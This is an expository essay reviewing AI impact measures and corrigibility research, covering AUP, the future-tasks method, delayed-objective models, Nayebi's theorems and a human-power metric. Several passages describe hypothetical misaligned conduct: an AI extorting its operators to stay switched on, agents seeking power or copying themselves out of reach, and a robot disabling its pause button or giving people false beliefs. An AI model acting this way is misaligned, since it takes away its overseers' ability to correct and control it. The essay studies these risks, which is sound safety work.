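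Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested a goal of the form that Turner had ruled out, which was never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, including in computer simulations. Turner accepted that AUP does nothing about suffering in minds that an AI simulates as part of its own reasoning. His formalism places that reasoning outside the environment, and he considered the problem separate. He also doubted that people have this goal. If it means that extreme suffering must never happen, they have already failed. If they learned that one instance had occurred in the distant past, they would not think the universe permanently ruined. He said that people want as little extreme suffering as possible.

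Dai replied that people might particularly want to avoid being responsible for such suffering. There is also still a great deal to lose, because a superintelligent AI could cause far worse suffering than any in history.

Dai's example works even without an absolute goal. Suppose an AI spends an hour running a simulation that contains an enormous amount of suffering, then deletes it. Afterwards, the AI and everyone outside the simulation have the same abilities as before, so a measure based on ability gives a score near zero. Anyone who wants as little suffering as possible would still call this a catastrophe, and nobody can undo it. Turner had asked critics for a terrible outcome with a low objective impact and said he had yet to see one. This seems to be one, unless one excludes simulated minds, as he does.

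Dai also suggested that an AI, even without simulating minds, might threaten extreme suffering to extort something, and that this might take less physical disruption than doing its task honestly. Turner expected AUP to discourage this, because extortion usually brings power and would make the victims more likely to switch the agent off. Dai answered that the AI could extort a different group of people and force them to keep quiet, or extort its operators and force them to leave it on. Turner thought the threat against the operators would lack credibility, since AUP evaluates each action as if the agent then stopped, which would give people time to respond. That holds in AUP's calculation, but the operators would face an agent that could keep acting. Turner's only reply about the threat against other people was that it depended on what the extortion was for.

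### People's reactions as a source of values

The proof about the two worlds has a gap. People with different values behave differently, and AUP penalises an agent for changing the chance that they will shut it down. In a world where people prized human superiority at games, they would rush to switch AlphaGo off, so an AUP agent that expected this would receive a higher penalty. Turner said these approval incentives give AUP a moderate awareness of values, although nobody supplies it with values.

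Shah welcomed the effect but thought it undermined the claim to objectivity. If AUP depends mostly on approval, he said, it is a way of learning values and not an impact measure. Turner replied that the formula needs no learned values as an input. Both descriptions are accurate, because designers can write the formula without knowing what people want, but an agent that uses it has to know a good deal about this to predict when people will switch it off.

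Approval can stop an agent from doing things that people would punish, but it doesn't lower the penalty for a large change they would welcome. Shah pointed out that if an asteroid were approaching, the AI could not deflect it, even if it knew that everybody wanted it to. He also suspected, though not strongly, that any AUP setting that let an AI design a robot to care for the elderly would also allow a catastrophe when the AI had some other goal.

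### When the intended use has a high impact

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a difficulty that arises even with ordinary values. He wanted AI to help design and enforce agreements on dangerous technology, negotiate, improve institutions and build better-aligned AI. He thought the most likely disaster was a gradual one, in which AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated until people have to rely on it for everything and can no longer choose their own future. He asked in what sense this disaster has a higher objective impact than the uses he hoped for.

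If it has no higher impact, then $d(c)/d(g)$ is at most 1 and no value of $\lambda$ works. Christiano saw one situation in which low impact would be exactly what people need: they can build an AI that would transform the world, have all agreed not to, and worry about doing so by accident. He considered this coherent but unlikely.

Turner answered that a limit on each agent would at least slow things down. A good measure would also ensure that several agents together never exceed the sum of their budgets. That would be valuable, but ten thousand agents with a budget of 10 units each could use 100,000 units, and the property would not stop them from all pushing in the same direction. Turner also hoped for systems that only answer technical questions, which people could use to work on alignment. He acknowledged that acting on the answers would not obviously be low-impact.

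He later listed competition among the reasons for pessimism that he found at least reasonable. If powerful AI arrives before anyone can align it, the first person to set a budget too high, or to discard the measure, could undo everyone else's restraint. The less useful low-impact agents are, the more tempted people will be to do this.

For the values people actually have, Shah's claim is a conjecture. He said he had not proved it and that his argument was not strong enough for everyone to accept. Turner warned against such sweeping claims because people had wrongly thought earlier problems with impact measures were unsolvable. He compared those people to someone who concludes that human-level AI will take thousands of years because they cannot see how to build it. Shah replied that he only wanted anyone proposing a new measure to explain how it gets around his argument. This request seems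 fair, since nobody has fully answered Christiano's question or Dai's example.

### Published theorems

The published theorems closest to the conjecture do not settle it, mainly because of what they assume.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with $L$ attributes and an agent whose reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which pursuing any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes people arbitrarily badly off. It shows that people can do better if the reward depends on the full state of the world, or if they can revise it over time. Penalizing changes to the whole state is one way to make a reward depend on the full state, so this result gives some support to impact measures.

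A theorem by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, looks at first like a proof of Shah's conjecture. Let $r^*$ be the reward function that represents what people want and $\hat r$ the one they give the agent. If a highly capable agent that maximises $\hat r$ is to avoid catastrophe, then

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big).$$

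The left side is the number of bits that $\hat r$ contains about human values. On the right, $V^\dagger$ is the level of performance below which the result counts as a catastrophe, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above what an agent achieves by maximising a reward unrelated to those values. The divergence $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows as $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$ move apart. Finally, $p$ is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

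Designers would have to supply at least 499 million bits if $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 2^{-1000}$ and $p = 10^{-6}$. Marklund and colleagues expect far more in practice. They suggest one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and designers might need millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out unattainable.

An objective penalty fixed in advance contains no bits about $r^*$, so subtracting it from $\hat r$ cannot help to meet the bound. An objective penalty can still make a capable agent safe, as Shah's idle-agent penalty does with no information about values. The theorem does not apply to Shah's penalty, which depends on what the agent does, because it covers only rewards for outcomes, chosen before the agent learns about its environment. It also does not cover AUP and the inaction baselines, which depend on the agent's model of what would happen if it did nothing.

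The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. This rules out Turner's view that low-impact outcomes are acceptable as a group. A second version groups similar outcomes together but still assumes that the values of different groups are independent.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. They constrain the agent to stay close to a default, which is a mixture of the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or human values. They show that for any limit above zero on the number of bits of information in the reward, some reward within that limit and some degree of constraint make the agent do better than the default. The proof assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the default policies turn out unequally good. This is probably the nearest thing to a proof that restraint and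 usefulness are compatible when designers can say little about values. However, the improvement may be tiny, it holds only on average, and the theorem does not identify the reward that achieves it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any margin of error in describing human values, however small, some description within that margin is catastrophic to optimise. The proof uses a rather unnatural example, and according to the paper, most natural descriptions that meet a strict standard are probably well aligned. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that every nearly correct description is safe to optimise, but it does not show that designers would choose a bad one.

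Nayebi proves a negative and a positive theorem about corrigibility. The negative theorem states that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can tamper with its reward, shutdown earns 0 forever, and the reward is positive in some catastrophic states. The last assumption rules out any impact penalty large enough to make those states unattractive.

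The positive theorem applies Nayebi's five-part utility to a one-round game in which the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The task reward must stay between $-B$ and $B$, and the AUP term must have enough weight that even the smallest impact penalty outweighs the largest difference in task reward, $2B$. If $B = 1$ and the smallest penalty is 0.1, the AUP term needs more than 20 times the weight of the task. The agent then never accepts an impact penalty for the sake of the task, much like the agent that Shah described.

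Nayebi proves that people are no worse off on average if shutdown itself isn't harmful and they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to do worse than shutdown. But they may gain nothing from the agent. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and benefit are independent in general, so a corrigible agent can still do harm, and an agent can benefit people while resisting correction.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids permanent idleness by relaxing its penalty whenever nothing goes wrong. After each action, its controller sets

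$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed harm, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ the step size. With a target of 5% and $\eta = 1$, one full violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.95, and 19 harmless steps bring it back down. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of situations. It requires somebody to recognise harm, which brings values back in, and it tolerates harm at the target rate. That is reasonable for coding errors but not for extinction, after which there is no next step at which to raise $\lambda$.

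### Sorting the conflicts

Most conflicts between individual properties are less fundamental than the one Shah described. Some are contradictions that no design can remove, while others arise only with a particular baseline or disappear if designers write the task reward well. A few have other causes.

| Conflict | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring human values, but protecting the bucket of water that somebody treasures | Logical contradiction | Only people's preferences distinguish it from any other bucket |
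| Being objective, safe and useful for every possible set of values | Logical contradiction | The same plan can be useful under one set and catastrophic under another |
| Being objective, safe and useful for actual human values | Unknown | Nobody has proved or refuted it |
| Being safe to stop at every stage, but allowing surgery | Logical contradiction | Stopping midway would kill the patient |
| Never encouraging offsetting, but closing the door or stopping at the red light | Logical contradiction as worded | Both actions undo something the agent set in motion |
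| Penalising changes, but leaving a rescued vase alone | Task reward | A reward for each step the vase is intact can outweigh the penalty |
| Penalising changes, but letting people eat their sushi | Starting-state baseline | The meal counts as a change from the start |
| Avoiding both clinginess and scapegoating | Mainly the initial inaction baseline | The agent pays for more and more of what people do in response to it |
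| Not encouraging offsetting, but finishing the nuclear plant safely | Stepwise baseline | The radiation has become the default |
| Not encouraging offsetting, but restraining successors | Stepwise baseline | The penalty vanishes once the original agent does nothing |
| Limiting impact, but not manipulating the supervisor | Planning across tasks | The agent prefers a task with a smaller penalty tomorrow |
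| Measuring ability, but not rewarding an agent for restricting itself | Deviation measure | Giving up unused options lowers the penalty under all three baselines |

Whether the properties contradict each other over offsetting depends on how broad the ban on it is. If the ban only stops the agent from offsetting the result the task was meant to achieve, the agent may still close the door, and designers can protect the result through the task reward.

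Some requirements are compatible. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the size of an effect all at once. It is harder to meet these requirements while also making the agent stop harm that it has already set in motion. Krakovna, posting as Vika, noted that the starting-state baseline avoids this tradeoff. But that baseline encourages interference, as *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of her team's work and Turner's, also reports.

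A conflict that arises under only one baseline can therefore still be hard to avoid. Some other baseline avoids each such conflict in the table, but none of the three avoids them all. The initial inaction baseline, combined with a reward for every step in which the task remains done, probably comes closest. This combination gives the agent reasons to close the door, make the plant safe and leave the vase on the floor, and it still penalises a successor that destroys options. But it does not stop the agent from gaining power through a successor, and the agent still has more reason over time to steer people back toward the lives they would have led without it.

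## Deriving the requirements from a stated purpose

In July 2020 Turner added a note to his list of sixteen properties, saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. He had already explained why in a comment on *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019), a review of relative reachability and AUP. He suspected that people who argued about a property were really arguing about whether it would lead to good results, and that each had a different idea of what impact measures were for. He wanted to state the purpose first and then ask which designs achieve it. He still thought Shah's three earlier requirements (objectivity, safety and usefulness) were about right.

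### Two failures to prevent

Turner started from how people would use such an agent. Designers specify a goal, the agent pursues it well, and the designers revise the goal if they don't like what the agent does. The first goal can be wrong, as long as the AI ends up doing the right thing after a few corrections. Turner saw two ways for this to fail:

- The agent changes the world so that what people want becomes impossible or much more expensive, even for an agent with the right goal.
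- The agent gains or keeps so much power that people can no longer correct it properly.

For example, a robot told to clear a building site might cut down an old wood before the robot's owners can say they wanted to keep it. Correcting the robot's goal would not bring the wood back. If the robot had also copied itself onto computers its owners couldn't reach, they could not correct its goal at all.

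Stating the purpose settles several disputes about the desired properties. Penalising gains in ability makes sense if people also have to be able to correct the agent, but is hard to justify if the measure only has to prevent damage. Shah's idle agent fails because an agent that never acts never ends up doing the right thing. The purpose also explains why an agent should close the door on its way to the store but leave a rescued vase on the floor. A broken vase makes it harder for people to get what they want later, however it breaks.

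### The conjecture about power

Turner conjectured that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a goal counts as aligned if its optimal policies do what people want, considering only policies that stay optimal as the agent cares more about the future. There are exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an agent that values hurting people has a reason to do so apart from any incentive to seek power.

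If the conjecture is true, designers may be able to replace most of the list with the single requirement that the agent achieve its goal without gaining power. In early 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. Assuming it was, he gave this approach an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe, so the chance of both was about 60%. He was much less confident that anyone could write the limit on gaining power as a simple formula.

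The conjecture gives a good reason to limit an agent's power, but it doesn't show that limiting power is enough. A commenter in the discussion headed *Human values are complicated and fragile* used an analogy to warn against reading too much into it. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily survive if they had some. Similarly, an agent that seeks no power might still cause a catastrophe by other means. Krakovna's example of an AI that designs viruses and carelessly lets one escape seems to be such a case.

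### Staying able to do the next task

The future-tasks method addresses Turner's first concern, that an agent may put people's goals out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues derive its bonus in four steps.

1. After the current task, the agent will get one more task in the same environment. Nobody resets the room in between, so a vase that it breaks now will still be broken then.
2. The current task may end at any step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the probability that it continues, so it ends with probability $1-\gamma$. This is the origin of the factor $D$ in the bonus.
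3. The agent does not know what the next task will be. It assumes that task $i$ has probability $F(i)$ and earns a reward of 1 for reaching that task's goal state.
4. If the agent needs $N_i(s)$ steps to get there from state $s$, the reward is worth $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ to it now.

Adding up the possible tasks gives

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

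An older idea is to reward the agent for being able to return to the starting state. This is the special case in which that return is the only possible future task. The general version also accounts for the size of an irreversible change, because a larger change rules out more future tasks.

This derivation does not imply that the agent will leave other people alone. Krakovna and colleagues get that result by adding a separate premise, that the agent should depart from the default only to do its current task. The imaginary twin in the full method comes from this premise.

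Extending the earlier sushi calculation to vases shows what the twin changes. As before, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$, and the next task is equally likely to need the object intact or used up. The agent can use it up in one step but never restore it. Without the twin, ending the current task is worth 0.95 with the object intact and 0.5 with it used up. The table shows the bonus the agent gains by keeping the object intact.

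| Object | What happens by default | Gain without the twin | Gain with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the agent's path | It stays intact | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Sushi on a belt | Somebody eats it | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Vase rescued from a belt | It breaks | 0.45 | −0.05 |

People want the agent to protect both vases and leave the sushi alone, but neither version gives it those incentives. The sushi and the rescued vase are mathematically the same problem, because each would be gone by default and the agent can prevent that. They differ only in whether people want the agent to do so. Krakovna and colleagues use the task reward to protect the rescued vase.

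Designers could instead encode the difference in $F$, by making future tasks much more likely to need the sushi eaten than uneaten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning $F$ from human feedback. This might supply such information, but the measure would then depend on human values.

The experiments fit this analysis. The agent took the sushi in every episode without the twin and in none with it. Both versions avoided side effects in the other gridworlds. A reward for reversibility failed whenever the task required something irreversible, such as collecting coins that then disappear. A neural-network approximation of the full method reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. In the largest level, which was too big for the exact method, the agent using the approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

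### An objective revealed after a delay

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) starts from a similar purpose but allows any goal that depends on the state of the world. It compares the agent to a restaurant before its first customer arrives, when the staff do not know what anyone will order and so should prepare for a range of dishes.

In their model, a person knows the true reward function $R$ and the agent knows only how likely each possible $R$ is. At some random time the person reveals $R$ completely, and from then on the agent follows the best policy for it. Until then, the agent can do no better than collect the average reward $\bar{R}$ while staying in a good position for whatever it learns. If the person reveals $R$ with the same probability $p$ at every step, the best behaviour before that moment maximises

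$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve on $R$ from state $s$.

Suppose the agent can wait in either a hasty state or a careful one. The hasty state gives an average reward of 1 per step and is worth 10 on average once the agent knows the goal. The careful state gives an average reward of only 0.8 per step but is worth 14 once the agent knows the goal. If $p$ is the probability of correction at each step, the careful state is better when $4p > 0.2(1-p)$, or $p > 1/21$. The agent should therefore wait in the careful state if its designers expect to correct it in fewer than 21 steps on average.

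This gives a meaning to the penalty weight $\lambda$, which designers otherwise have to tune. Turner and colleagues show that the agent also behaves optimally if it maximises

$$\bar{R}(s_t) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s'_t) - V^*_R(s_t)\big],$$

where $s'_t$ is the state at the same time under some baseline policy followed from the start. The weight is the odds that the correction comes at a given step, about 0.11 if $p = 0.1$. If nobody will ever correct the agent, the weight is zero and the model gives no reason for caution.

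The formula resembles AUP, but its baseline doesn't affect the agent's choice, because $V^*_R(s'_t)$ is the same whatever the agent does. The agent would therefore protect its options by taking the sushi. The formula also has no absolute value, so it rewards gains in ability where AUP penalises them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived AUP or any other existing measure from their model.

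Rewarding ability makes this model a poor guide to keeping an agent correctable. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own power may prevent people in its environment from correcting it. Their mathematics does not capture this danger, because the person reveals $R$ at a time that the agent cannot influence. An agent that believed a person would reveal its true goal would welcome correction, since knowing that goal can only help it. But an agent that receives $R'$ as its reward gains from being able to do things, whether or not anybody corrects it.

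The table shows which requirements follow from each derivation.

| Requirement | Future tasks without the twin | Future tasks with the twin | Delayed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid irreversible losses, especially large ones | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Close the door to save the vase | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Leave a rescued vase alone | Follows | Left to the task reward | Follows |
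| Leave other people's sushi alone | Does not follow | Proved without randomness | Does not follow |
| Gain nothing by giving up unused options | Follows | Does not follow | Follows |
| Accept shutdown | Does not follow | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| Avoid gaining power | Does not follow | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| Need no information about human values | Depends on the choice of tasks | Depends on the choice of tasks | Depends on the choice of goals |

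Turner and colleagues tested AUP against this purpose in two of the gridworlds from *Conservative Agency*. They let an agent act for ten steps, then gave it a new goal and added up its reward before and after the change. In Options, where the side effect is trapping a crate, AUP did better than an agent without a penalty on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In Damage, where the side effect is bumping into a person, AUP did better on only 493.

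AUP's advantage was much clearer on the goal the designers had in mind, at 472 and 495 points, and it lost only 2 and 20 points on the opposite goal. An agent that has spared the crate can still trap it if somebody turns out to want that, but trapping it is irreversible. However, the agent behaved the same way when Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from AUP's penalty, which made losses of ability lower the penalty. These tests therefore provide little evidence about which deviation measure best serves the purpose.

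### Reward functions and goals

Both derivations treat a reward function as the agent's goal, an assumption Turner came to reject for reasons he gave in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His paper with Saxena and Tadepalli includes the same caution. It adds that a formula for the motives one wants in an AI does not explain how to train an AI to have them, and it calls that training problem the top technical challenge in alignment.

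The same caution applies to proofs about the properties on Turner's list. Starting from a purpose helps designers choose a formula, but they still need evidence that training an agent on it produces the intended behaviour.

### Correction as the purpose

Nayebi starts from the need to keep an agent correctable and takes the requirements from a 2015 paper by Soares and other researchers. An agent should shut down when asked, never prevent people from asking, and never bring about its own shutdown. Any successor it builds should accept shutdown too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its goal.

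Nayebi's five-part utility meets the central requirement almost by definition, because its highest-ranked part gives the agent +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it. The one-round proof mainly shows that the other four parts, including AUP in fourth place, can never outweigh the highest-ranked one.

A further theorem covers many rounds, agents that learn the five parts imperfectly, and agents that create others. It needs a very short-sighted agent, because each safety margin has to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Let $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$ be the weights of the five parts and $B$ the limit on the task reward. The margin for the AUP part is at most $\alpha_4$, so the theorem requires

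$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5) > \frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha_4.$$

This is possible only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Nayebi gives a looser limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case, still far below the 0.996 used in *Conservative Agency*. For larger values of $\gamma$, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping every round's total reward to the same range would not be enough, because it would also shrink the safety margins.

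The guarantees are also weak when these conditions hold:

- **Violations.** With $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound on the chance of a violation within ten rounds is over a billion times the agent's error, measured relative to the safety margins.
- **Loss of control.** Nayebi represents this with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds without a violation, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of passing the halfway mark is below about 99%.
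- **Benefit to people.** The guarantee requires the expected task reward in every round to be at least $B$, which is also the most it can be. Even then, it allows no error at all.

The theorem handles successors by assuming that each one inherits the same five parts. Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Such a program could solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible. Designers can therefore hope to verify particular designs or limited periods, but no general test will give them the confidence Turner wanted from "robust".

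### Human power as the purpose

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure people's abilities directly instead of the agent's. Their robot considers many goals a person might have, without trying to learn which ones the person actually has. For each goal $g$ it estimates $V_h(g)$, the probability that person $h$ would achieve it, given the person's limited rationality and other people's behaviour. With the settings they use in their experiment, the person's power in bits is

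$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^2.$$

Squaring each outcome's probability makes reliable choices count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits.

The robot adds up $2^{-W_h}$ over all people and tries to keep the total low. If a person loses their last choice between two options, their term rises from 1/2 to 1. Giving more power to one person who already has two certain options cannot offset this, because that person's term is at most 1/2 and never reaches zero. The formula therefore protects people who have little power. It also covers the robot that locks its owner out of a workshop, because the owner's power falls if the door stays locked.

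Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of these sums from requirements like those in social choice theory, such as treating all people alike. Other features are design choices. Heitzig and Potham use simple models to argue for corrigibility but do not prove it. In one model, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot cannot help anyone. If it considers itself helpful enough, it may disable the pause button too. People could then no longer correct it, which is one of the failures Turner wanted to prevent. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this increased their power overall.

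The only experiment used a small gridworld in which a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. An impact penalty alone would not produce this useful behaviour. But the method rewards large changes if they give people more options, so it puts no limit on impact.

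### The choices that remain

Each purpose leaves designers with choices that depend on human values.

| Purpose | What designers still have to choose |
|---|---|
| Staying able to do a later task | Which tasks are likely, and what counts as the default |
| Being ready for a delayed objective | Which goals are possible, and how soon correction will come |
| Staying correctable | How to rank the five parts, and which auxiliary goals to use |
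| Preserving human power | Who counts as human, which social norms apply, and how much inequality to accept |

Designers can try to avoid some of these choices by treating every state or goal as equally likely, but the result then depends on how they describe the world, as it does for relative reachability. Turner and colleagues admit that the distribution over goals is hard to specify and hope that existing measures are not very sensitive to it. Their results in Damage suggest that a uniform distribution may sometimes give little guidance.

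A stated purpose at least makes these choices visible. A designer who sets $F$ has to say what people may want later, and others can dispute the answer. It is harder to argue about whether a measure is a "natural kind". But people who agree on this method can still choose different purposes, with very different results for the pause button. A robot built to preserve human power may disable the button for people's own good, while Nayebi's ranking puts deference above every benefit the robot could provide.
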